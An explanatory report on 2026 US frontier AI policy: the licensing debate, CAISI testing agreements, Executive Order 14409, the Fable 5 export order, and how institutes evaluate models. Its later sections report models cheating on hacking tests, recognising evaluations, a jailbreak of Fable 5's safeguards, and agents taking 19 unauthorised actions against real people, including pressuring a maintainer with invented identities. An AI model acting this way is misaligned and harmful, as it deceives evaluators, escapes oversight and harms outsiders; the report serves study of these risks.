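A power to block releases works much like a licence requirement, because a company cannot sell its product until an official approves it. Opponents worry that officials would be slow. Developers release new models every few months, while the Food and Drug Administration can take years to make a decision, as Sexton concedes. House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN in September that if Congress rushed into regulation, the United States would lose the AI race to China. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, told the companies to regulate themselves.

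OpenAI's deadline addresses the delay, but it also lets untested models be released whenever CAISI falls behind. That could happen often, given that Sexton puts CAISI's budget at $15 million and wants at least $100 million a year. As for self-regulation, a company can leave a voluntary scheme at any time, including the current one under Executive Order 14409.

Political misuse is a harder problem, because a government that can block a model for safety reasons can also use that power to punish a company it dislikes. Sexton replies that the federal government already has an informal veto and used it in June, when it issued an export-control order against Fable 5. By his account, another company had found a way around the model's safeguards and called officials who had taken no part in the earlier evaluations. The government later lifted the order without explaining what had changed. It issued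 no such order against OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which Sexton considers similarly capable.

The episode shows that officials can intervene in release decisions even without a licensing law. A law would not necessarily make those decisions fair, and under the FRONTIER Act a political appointee would still make them. Amodei's proposal tries to limit the danger of unfair decisions by confining the power to four risks, requiring a third-party assessment first, and adding protections against favouritism. Those limits would matter more than whether the tester is public or private.

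Khan's analysis also shows a gap in the aviation comparison. Aircraft inspectors work from agreed tests, but there is no accepted way to measure loss of control or AI systems' ability to improve themselves, and even tests for hacking and weapons lack an agreed method. Loss of control and self-improvement are two of Anthropic's four grounds for blocking a release. A regulator deciding on those grounds today would have to rely on judgement, and a company could reasonably complain that it had no standard to meet.

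Compulsory testing may also favour large firms, which can spread the cost over more revenue. Khan compares the audits and evaluations in OpenAI's blueprint to a tollbooth that a start-up reaches just as it tries to join the frontier, and notes that the blueprint does not specify where the threshold would be or who would pay. Anthropic's size limits would largely address this concern, because a start-up would have no duties until it was earning or spending hundreds of millions of dollars. However, they would also exempt a small company with a dangerous model. California's legislators accepted the same trade-off in SB 53. They acknowledged in the bill's findings that smaller developers may pose catastrophic risks in future and that further legislation may then be needed.

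The most practical objection concerns preemption, the power of Congress to override state law. OpenAI wants Congress to adopt the core of the state laws nationally and then override them, an approach it calls "reverse federalism". Khan warns that Congress could cancel the state laws in a day, while CAISI would need years to build the tests that are supposed to replace them. Until then, companies might face neither the state laws nor the federal tests. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 is a discouraging precedent because, four years after Congress passed it, the incidents that companies must report still have no settled definition.

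Supporters of preemption reply that companies need one set of rules, and the three states already differ on deadlines, audits and registration. In an executive order of 11 December 2025, President Trump also criticized "50 discordant" state standards and told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Anthropic would allow preemption only if the federal law is at least as strong as the company's own proposal, and only for the safety functions that law covers. Congress could also keep each state duty in force until its federal replacement is working, which would eventually give companies a single standard without a gap in disclosure requirements.

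### Congress before and after the November elections

OpenAI's July incident increased support for federal action. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their AI bill by mid-September. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, told Reuters he wanted safety protocols in law by the end of the year. He declined to endorse a bill backed by Democrat Amy Klobuchar and Republican Ted Cruz because much of it dealt with disclosure after an incident, and he thought the point was to prevent incidents.

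On 29 September, Warner asked the Senate to pass a mandatory review bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, by unanimous consent. A single objection defeats such a request, and Cruz objected, according to Warner's office, which Belmore (2026) cited in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*. Because the Senate never voted, there is little evidence of how many senators would have supported the bill. Wider talks were failing too, and on the same day Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that senators might not even introduce a bipartisan bill before the election. Also that day, Johnson appeared with AI executives at the White House and promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

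The elections on 3 November gave Democrats control of both chambers from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act and may proceed without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. The new version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal law. It would also widen incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when companies use AI to build better AI.

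Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The new majorities make hearings and a House vote much more likely. But most bills need 60 votes to overcome a Senate filibuster, so Democrats will still need at least four Republicans. They are also well short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override a presidential veto. State legislatures may therefore move first. Democrats won full control of six more states in November, and legislators there can copy the text of the three existing laws.

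## United States government access to models before release

Federal testers often get access to a model before the public does, sometimes weeks before, while the state laws give officials only documents about it. This access comes under agreements that companies sign voluntarily and, since June 2026, under Executive Order 14409, which set up a separate review for models with strong hacking abilities. Outsiders learn very little from that review because officials have classified the test that identifies dangerous models and have not published the review's rules.

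### The agreements with CAISI

On 5 May 2026, CAISI, the federal testing institute, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic had worked with the institute since 2024 and had renegotiated their terms to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Meta was not among the five companies.

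CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. The agreements allow it to evaluate models before and after release and do joint research with the developers, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of state-of-the-art models that were still unreleased.

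Developers frequently give CAISI versions of a model with reduced safeguards or none. This lets CAISI test the model itself, whereas an outsider who buys access to Fable 5 ends up measuring its classifiers. Staff from other agencies can join the evaluations, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments. CAISI mainly looks at hacking, biological weapons and chemical weapons.

These arrangements have a weak legal basis. No statute requires a company to sign an agreement, and Congress has never given CAISI permanent legal standing. Howard Lutnick renamed it as commerce secretary, and a commerce secretary could reorganise it about as easily. NIST's announcement mentions no minimum testing period, no deadline for companies to hand over a model and no penalty for failing to do so.

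The centre is also subject to political pressure. Its previous director, Collin Burns, lost the job after four days, and White House officials had reportedly worried about his ties to his former employer, Anthropic. In June, administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

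### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. Its full text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 gave several agencies 60 days to set up this procedure:

1. The government builds a classified benchmark of hacking ability and sets the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
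2. A developer that wants to take part asks the government whether a model under development reaches that level.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose which partners get early access.

As with Project Glasswing, the purpose is defensive. The partners are supposed to use the model to find and fix weaknesses in critical infrastructure. Elsewhere, the order directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get such tools.

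Only hacking ability counts towards the threshold. A model that gave expert help with biological weapons but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the procedure, although CAISI might still test it under its own agreement.

The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects electronic intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks, sets the threshold after consulting other officials. It is less clear who decides whether a particular model has reached it, because the order provides only for developers to "engage the Federal Government" on that question. Presumably the NSA decides this too, since it runs the classified tests.

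The 30 days count back from the release to trusted partners, which may come well before general release. Mythos Preview's early-access customers had the model by 26 March. If they had counted as trusted partners and Anthropic had offered the full 30 days, the government would have had the model by 24 February, the day Anthropic's own staff began using it. But 30 days is a maximum, so a developer that gave the government a model one day before its partners got it would also be within the terms of the order.

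An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. A 90-day review starting on 24 February would have made Anthropic's first outside users wait until 25 May. The other notable change added the Commerce Secretary to the officials whom the agencies must consult. Pompilio's *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026) notes that the signed text is otherwise nearly identical to the draft Politico published on 22 May.

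Section 3 ends with a provision that nothing "in this section" authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. This limits only section 3, so agencies keep the powers they already have under other laws. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a company could not rely on it to sue if officials kept a model for longer than agreed.

### The unpublished framework

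A White House official said the agencies had finished the detailed rules, known as the framework, by the deadline at the start of August, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August, officials went through the framework with staff from selected companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that officials did not plan to publish it and that the order does not require them to.

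According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on 9 September, officials did not let the companies at the meeting take away, scan or photograph the document, so the companies have been working largely from memory. Most of what the public knows comes from anonymous accounts of that meeting, especially those in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published the day it took place.

| | Text of the order | Press accounts of the framework |
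|---|---|---|
| Which models | Those above a classified threshold of hacking ability | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, neither of them clearly defined |
| Open-weight models | No mention | Left out, with a statement that the framework does not restrict them after release |
| Length of access | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners | A 30-day review before release |
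| Protection of the model | Rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure | High-security storage, detailed logs and limits on employees' access |
| Trusted partners | The developer and the government choose them together | No known criteria; unclear whether foreign governments qualify |
| Incidents before release | No mention | No process for reporting them publicly |

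If the reports are accurate, the framework's definition is broader and vaguer than the order's. "National security risks" could include biological weapons, which the order's threshold leaves out. Developers would find it harder to predict whether their models qualify. The exclusion of open-weight models may not last, since The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported on 5 August that the administration was considering extending the framework to them.

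The effect of the limits on employees' access depends on whose employees they cover. If they cover government staff, they would help prevent theft and leaks, which fits the order's mention of insider risk. If they cover the developer's own staff, they would restrict internal deployment for up to a month, which none of the three state laws does.

The lack of public incident reporting became more noticeable after a breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Axios, the breach exposed a gap in the plan, because a model can cause harm while its developer is still testing it. The government might learn of such an incident privately during a review, but the public would depend on the developer to disclose it.

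On 27 August, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and whether companies could still share theirs with foreign governments. So outsiders cannot tell whether the government has had access to a particular new model, or for how long.

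### The export-control order against Fable 5

Ten days after the president signed the order, the government used a power the order does not mention to remove a frontier model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, from the market. Anthropic had released the model on 9 June. The US government, Britain's AISI and several private organisations had helped test its safeguards in the weeks before its release.

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The directive covered all foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

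The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case, they also got it to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave the same exploit task to eight other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that all eight completed it.

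Anthropic had a stake in that result. But Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported that Anthropic had shown the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, and that she also thought the government's response was far out of proportion. Anthropic said that the directive gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had described the evidence only verbally.

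On 26 June, the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June in a letter from Lutnick, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic restored access on 1 July, 19 days after the directive.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, considered both extremely strong. If that is right, the government's own testers gave little support to the decision to withdraw the model. CAISI and the Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles export controls, are both part of the Commerce Department.

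After the dispute, the government had more access than before. Anthropic promised to give designated agencies earlier access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also promised computing power for government research and technical staff to work alongside the testers.

### Whether using a model counts as an export

The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the directive as the first known use of export controls of this kind. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains why the legal basis is doubtful. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice to one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. One rule cited in the letter covers military-intelligence users from certain countries, such as Russia and China, but the directive applied to all foreign nationals.

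The bigger difficulty is that users of Fable 5 receive only its answers, not its weights. Under US export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country, but only if the technology is "released". The Commerce Department said in 2016 that the possibility of access alone is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

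Commerce could reply that distillation makes this distinction less clear. The essay responds that a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct an ordinary program's source code from the version that customers run, yet the export rules do not treat showing a foreigner that version in the United States as an export. It is hard to see why the possibility of laborious copying should matter for models but not for ordinary software.

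Anthropic obeyed the directive at once. A company called Legion Legaltech challenged it in court on 23 June, and the government lifted the controls a week later. Even an uncertain legal power can stop a release, because a frontier model is most valuable in its first months and lawsuits take longer than that.

### GPT-5.6 and voluntary review in practice

OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.6, while Fable 5 was still offline. The National Cyber Director's office and the White House science office had asked OpenAI to limit the release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch.

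OpenAI agreed to the request because it thought this was the best route to a wide release within weeks. On 26 June, it gave the model to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company said that this kind of process should not become the "long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users and defenders.

CAISI then ran further tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July, a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI permission to go ahead (*Scoop*, 2026). The White House denied this. An official said that no such permission was "required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. OpenAI made the model generally available on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began (Axios, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work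 tool*, 2026).

On 17 July, CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's similar programme, Daybreak, now needed government approval for their lists of partners. The White House again called participation voluntary (Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*). The order describes the choice of partners as a collaboration, which is weaker than a right of approval.

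The system is formally voluntary. The order rules out a licence requirement, and Just Security argues that a president could not impose one without authority from Congress. No known rule required OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6.

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that the directive against Anthropic was an implicit threat to every other developer, and that OpenAI's cooperation two weeks later shows the threat worked. The timing supports this but doesn't prove it, because OpenAI may have had other reasons to agree, including its own uncertainty about the model's hacking abilities, which it gave as a reason for a phased release.

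The article also suggests that the administration punishes companies that refuse its requests. The Fable 5 case is poor evidence for that, because Anthropic had worked with government testers before the launch. The case is more worrying for developers than punishment for refusal would be, because it shows that a company can cooperate with the review and still lose its model three days after release.

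On the evidence so far, companies can legally refuse a review, but in June and July they did not control their release dates alone. In these cases, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI refused a request and released its model anyway, so it is unclear what the government would do if a company did.

### American testers before British ones

Britain's AISI has depended on the same companies for early access. In September 2026, the London newspaper City AM reported that companies had been asked to let US agencies test new models before the British institute does.

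The effect on Britain would depend on what happens after the American tests. If AISI got each model as soon as they ended, it would lose at most a few weeks, though those weeks would matter if its testers had to finish before a launch date the company had already set. AISI would be in a much worse position if the US government also had to approve it as a trusted partner. In August, the British government did not answer Axios' questions about whether it would qualify.

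An American-first rule would also remove a useful check. When two institutes test the same model independently, one may notice what the other missed, and either can tell its own government about a danger. If one country controls when its ally gets a model, it also has some control over what that ally knows.

### Secrecy and the NSA's two roles

The administration's order describes earlier rules as burdensome and promises to get the best and most secure technology into use quickly. In TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review*, Victoria Espinel, head of the Business Software Alliance, an industry trade group, praised the order as voluntary and phased.

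Supporters of keeping the framework secret have cited national security and said the document is still changing. There is a good case for hiding the benchmark itself, because adversaries would learn from a published test which hacking skills worry the NSA most, and a developer could tune its model to score just below the threshold.

Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute told The Daily Signal that officials may have good reasons to classify the benchmark but none to hide how the programme works. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objected that outsiders would not learn the criteria, who the trusted partners were or which companies the government had invited. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation has filed a freedom-of-information request for the document.

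Smaller developers complain that, as Semafor pointed out, a company that officials did not brief must decide without knowing the terms whether to submit a model. Briefed companies know how long a review takes and can plan their launches around it. Nolan (2026) reported that critics fear Washington may be quietly deciding which companies get a head start.

The NSA sets the threshold and probably judges which models pass it, and outsiders cannot check either decision. The agency also has its own use for hacking tools, because it breaks into foreign networks to collect intelligence. It might therefore set the threshold low to see more models, or want to use a model in its own operations during the review. The order calls for limits on how the government uses the models, but those limits are in the unpublished framework.

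Without published criteria, outsiders would struggle to tell favouritism from an honest decision. The Center for American Progress imagines officials naming one political party's national committee as a trusted partner before an election and refusing the other, or holding back one company's model while letting a rival's go ahead. In the same article, it accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate.

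As a remedy, it proposes a law that would let the executive restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. The law would make the government's power more explicit and easier to challenge. It would have helped in June, when Anthropic had no public standard to argue against.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes a narrower change, adding independent assessment to the existing order. The assessors would come from federally funded research centres, which outside organisations such as universities and non-profit companies run for the government. The federation also wants published criteria for trusted partners, according to its summary in *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*.

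Such research centres are a sensible choice because some already do classified work and could check the NSA's results without making the benchmark public. They rely on federal contracts, so they would not be fully independent, but a second group of experts would make it harder for one agency to set a convenient threshold or overlook a favoured company's model.

The public would not learn from either the assessors or the partner criteria which models the government has reviewed. After each general release, officials could publish the model's name, the dates of the review and whether the model passed the threshold. Outsiders could then see whether the government had examined a frontier model before the public could use it, and the disclosure would reveal little about the benchmark.

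## How government institutes test a model and what the tests can miss

Government institutes test a frontier model by running it several times on each of a set of tasks with known solutions and comparing its success rate with those of earlier models. The developer provides access under a voluntary agreement and usually sets the launch date, which is the testers' deadline. Britain's AISI publishes its task designs, numbers of attempts and compute limits, so one of its evaluations makes a good example.

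### AISI's evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic never put Claude Mythos Preview on general sale, so most researchers could not test its hacking ability themselves. Some of the best outside evidence comes from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026.

AISI began with capture-the-flag challenges. In each one, the model has to break into a simulated system and retrieve a hidden string of letters and numbers, called the flag. Scoring is easy because the model either produces the right string or doesn't. On the two hardest of four difficulty levels, each model had five runs of up to 50 million tokens each. Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

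A real attack chains dozens of such steps across several machines. To test whether models can do this, AISI built The Last Ones, a cyber range that simulates a company's network. The attack takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control, and AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview had ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. It was the first model to finish the whole attack, which it did three times, and it completed 22 steps on average.

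Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous flagship, averaged 16 steps. AISI gave both models ten attempts and the same token limit, so it can say with some confidence that the newer one is better at this kind of work. This comparison is more useful than the newer model's score alone, because nobody knows how much damage a model that completes 22 steps could do elsewhere.

The range was easier to attack than a well-run company's network because it had no active defenders and little defensive software, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once someone had given it access to the network. The model could not finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which focuses on industrial control systems. But it got stuck on the range's ordinary IT systems, so the failure was little evidence of whether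 it could attack industrial equipment.

A month later, AISI tested a newer snapshot of the same model. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that the new snapshot finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. Ten attempts is a small sample. If both snapshots had a 45 percent chance of finishing The Last Ones on each attempt (the average of the two results), luck alone would produce a gap of three or more successes about a quarter of the time. The Cooling Tower result is better evidence of improvement, because no model had finished that range before.

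### Biology, autonomy and versions without safeguards

AISI tests models in biology and chemistry with two private sets of questions on general knowledge, experiment design and laboratory technique. Human experts average 38 percent on the biology set and 48 percent on the chemistry set. A model first beat the biologists in 2024, and by December 2025 the leading models were far ahead of them. Officials can learn little from these scores about whether a novice could use the answers in a laboratory. AISI has since tried more practical tests, such as whether coding agents can rebuild published biological AI tools from limited information.

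Safeguards can distort these tests because a refusal can be scored as a wrong answer. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model scored 63 percent on 60 multiple-choice questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge. The score rose to 90 percent when OpenAI counted every refusal as correct. The expert baseline is 80 percent, so the model falls below or above it depending on how the tester scores refusals, which make up the equivalent of 16 questions.

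Testers can avoid most of this problem by using a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has set up not to refuse. SecureBio, a non-profit research organisation, received one when it tested Astra's biological abilities before release. Similarly, AISI can switch off developers' misuse classifiers in its hacking tests because the developers treat it as a trusted testing partner, according to its *Incident Report* (2026).

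Autonomy tests examine what a model can do, or will do, when it works for a long time without supervision. AISI's RepliBench, for example, measures abilities a model would need to copy itself without human help. AISI also simulated an AI company and asked Astra to help with safety research, to see whether it would sabotage the work. OpenAI reports that AISI found no sabotage.

### Time and access

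Outside testers often have only a few days. Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in AI models, had three days with a near-final version of Astra and could read the model's reasoning at high volume on only two of those days. AISI could not finish its agent-based tests of how well people could oversee the model, and warned that the short testing period limited the depth of its analysis.

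Sometimes an institute gets no access to a model. Ticong (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. Anthropic's work with AISI is voluntary, so AISI could not insist on access. The model did have some outside testing, though this can't replace testing by an institute that reports to a government. Anthropic reports that METR, a non-profit evaluator, reached findings consistent with the company's own on how much the model speeds up AI research.

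### What reaches the public

The developer usually learns the results before launch, when it can still fix problems, but the public may have to wait for the testers' own account. OpenAI summarised AISI's findings, including some unflattering ones, in Astra's system card on 3 September. AISI published its own post about the model's behaviour on 28 September.

CAISI's results are harder to find. According to Gizmodo's summary of the Wall Street Journal story, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told CAISI in June to pause its public reports, and some of his colleagues thought the executive order was giving another group work that CAISI already did. On 26 June, Senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote to Cairncross and the White House science director about the reported pause. The Commerce Department had already removed a section of its website describing CAISI's agreements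 with Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

The institutes still published some assessments. NIST lists a CAISI assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released on 16 June, and AISI published a joint assessment with CAISI of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, in July. The published assessments may cover less than before, however. In August, Representative Ro Khanna (2026) complained to the Commerce Department that CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing findings on content manipulation in its tests of Chinese models.

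CAISI does not appear to have published its own report on a new American frontier model since June. The public learns CAISI's opinions mostly from the companies. Anthropic, for example, reported that CAISI considered Fable 5's safeguards extremely strong. Companies have a reason to pass on good news, so their accounts are a poor substitute for CAISI's own reports.

### Why a score is usually a lower bound

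A successful test proves that a model can do something, but a model that fails might still succeed for a user with more time, money or skill. Elicitation means getting the best performance out of a model with good prompts, tools and sometimes extra training. OpenAI describes its results as a lower bound because longer runs or different tools could bring out abilities that neither it nor its outside testers saw.

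A model with a 10 percent chance of completing an attack on each attempt would fail ten attempts in a row about 35 percent of the time (0.9^10), and a tester might conclude that the model could not complete the attack. An attacker who made a hundred attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once.

Test results also depend on how many tokens a model can use per attempt. Mythos Preview's performance was still improving at 100 million tokens, and AISI expected it to do better with more. The institute later found that raising the limit also changes how fast frontier capabilities appear to advance.

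Token limits complicate AISI's best-known trend, the cyber time horizon. The horizon is the time a human would need for the longest hacking tasks that a model can complete with a given reliability. In November 2025, AISI estimated that it was doubling every eight months, or growing 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026, the estimated doubling time had fallen to 4.7 months at 80 percent reliability, or 5.9-fold growth a year. But the February estimate allowed only 2.5 million tokens per task, a fortieth of the limit on the cyber range. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded the trend even with that limit.

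The software around a model can matter even more than the token limit. This software, called a harness, passes information from the test to the model and carries out the actions the model chooses. ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar environments run by the organisation ARC Prize, shows how large the effect can be:

| Model | Standard setup | Setup adapted to OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
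| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 63% | 99% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |

Changing the harness raised GPT-6's score by 36 points, while upgrading to GPT-6.2 raised it by only 7.3 points on the standard setup. The September scores are from noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The later scores are from ARC Prize, as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

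noze argues that the higher score measures the complete system, not the model alone. That is true, but users also work with complete systems. The standard setup is fairer for ranking models, while the adapted one is better evidence of what a capable user could get from a model, provided the adapter doesn't supply part of the solution. For an institute assessing danger, the second question matters more. An institute that tested GPT-6 Astra before the adapter existed would have recorded 63 percent and been badly wrong about what the same weights could soon do.

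Two tests of Astra's hacking ability also led to different conclusions. Irregular, a private security lab, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's staff had the model attack a widely used browser, with up to 64 helper agents. After 29 hours, it had a working attack on a version that turned out to lack some protections, and after another 12 hours, the attack worked on the official release. The two groups may have meant different things by "hardened", but a test limited to one day would have missed both successes.

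Outside testers may also report on a weaker version of a model than the one that goes on sale, because developers make late changes. After release, users build better tools for the model. An institute must test the model again to keep its assessment current, as AISI did with Mythos Preview in May.

### Scores that are too high

Some scores overstate a model's ability. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, reports that every model the institute checked sometimes tried to cheat in hacking tests, for example by searching the internet for the answer. If the cheating works and nobody notices, the tester credits the model with a skill it hasn't shown.

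AISI checks transcripts by hand and knows of no successful cheating in its published results. These checks take time, which is scarce before a launch. According to AISI, cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Asking models about their behavior doesn't reliably reveal cheating, because they described their attempts to cheat as wrong less than half the time.

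Training data can also inflate a score. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspects that Astra's training data included information about some of these flaws. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw but succeeded with a different one that it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a second version of the test from flaws disclosed after the model's knowledge cutoff. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this version, so memory doesn't explain the whole improvement.

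### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, matters most when testers want to know how a model will behave. A model may follow the rules in a test and break them in ordinary use, or the reverse. Realistic test environments don't always prevent this awareness. In April 2026, AISI reported that an AI agent in one of its closed test environments had identified the institute by name, despite countermeasures.

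Apollo Research found such awareness in Astra's written reasoning in 41.1 percent of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6 percent at the maximum. GPT-5.5's rate at the high setting was 27.7 percent. Given Astra's rates and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates of bad behaviour it saw were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

These figures cover only awareness that models express in their written reasoning, so the true rates could be higher. Models also sometimes suspect a test when there is none. OpenAI found signs of evaluation awareness in 0.76 percent of the real coding tasks its staff gave to various models.

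OpenAI tried to make its tests more realistic by replaying 54,218 of those tasks and having each model produce a new final turn. Astra showed awareness in 9.6 percent of them and GPT-5.6 Sol in 2.8 percent. Astra had 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, and Sol had 73. Astra still had fewer when OpenAI left out every task in which either model voiced suspicion. This suggests that Astra really did behave better, although leaving out those tasks can't correct for suspicion that neither model expressed.

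### Two readings of Mythos Preview

Experts can also disagree about what good test results mean. Sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating the danger of Mythos Preview. They pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of hacking benchmarks, and that no catastrophe followed OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5. AISI's tests partly support them, since GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish one of the institute's simulated attacks.

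In June 2026, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reviewed the public evidence, distinguishing between finding a flaw and exploiting it, which means turning it into a working attack. According to a summary on the website jc-aiwiki, the paper concluded that the jump in exploitation was real and large. Mythos Preview was well past GPT-5.5 and about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, on which a model this good at exploitation would have arrived around November 2026 instead of April.

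The evidence on whether newer models are better at discovering software flaws is unclear. The number of newly reported flaws rose sharply after Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, but spending on the search also rose. More money would have turned up more flaws even with an older model. Separating the two effects would require giving an older model the same code and budget, which would be expensive.

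In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Rob Wiblin, host of The 80,000 Hours Podcast, put the chance that people had overstated the model's abilities at 50/50. Critics had called his early video on the model alarmist.

The lack of a catastrophe after GPT-5.5's launch is weak evidence for the sceptics, because it also depends on safeguards, defenders and whether anyone tried to cause one. Their benchmark argument is better, but two models can tie on a test that is too easy for both. AISI expects tests without active defences to stop distinguishing between the best models. Epoch's split verdict is the most convincing, and it matters in practice because a jump in exploitation gives defenders less time to fix flaws that are already public, even if the model finds no new ones.

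### Nineteen unauthorised actions

Testing can itself put outsiders at risk. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. Staff stopped all runs of the evaluation within an hour and reviewed the records. According to AISI, they found that AI agents had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations over four days.

The institute had been comparing two cyber ranges, using seven models and 122 runs. The 19 actions occurred in ten of those runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used invented identities to press a maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

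These results do not show that Mythos 5 does this in one run out of five, because the runs were not independent. Most of the actions came from a single sustained effort by one agent, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind. The conditions were also unusual, since AISI had switched off the classifiers and allowed access to the open internet.

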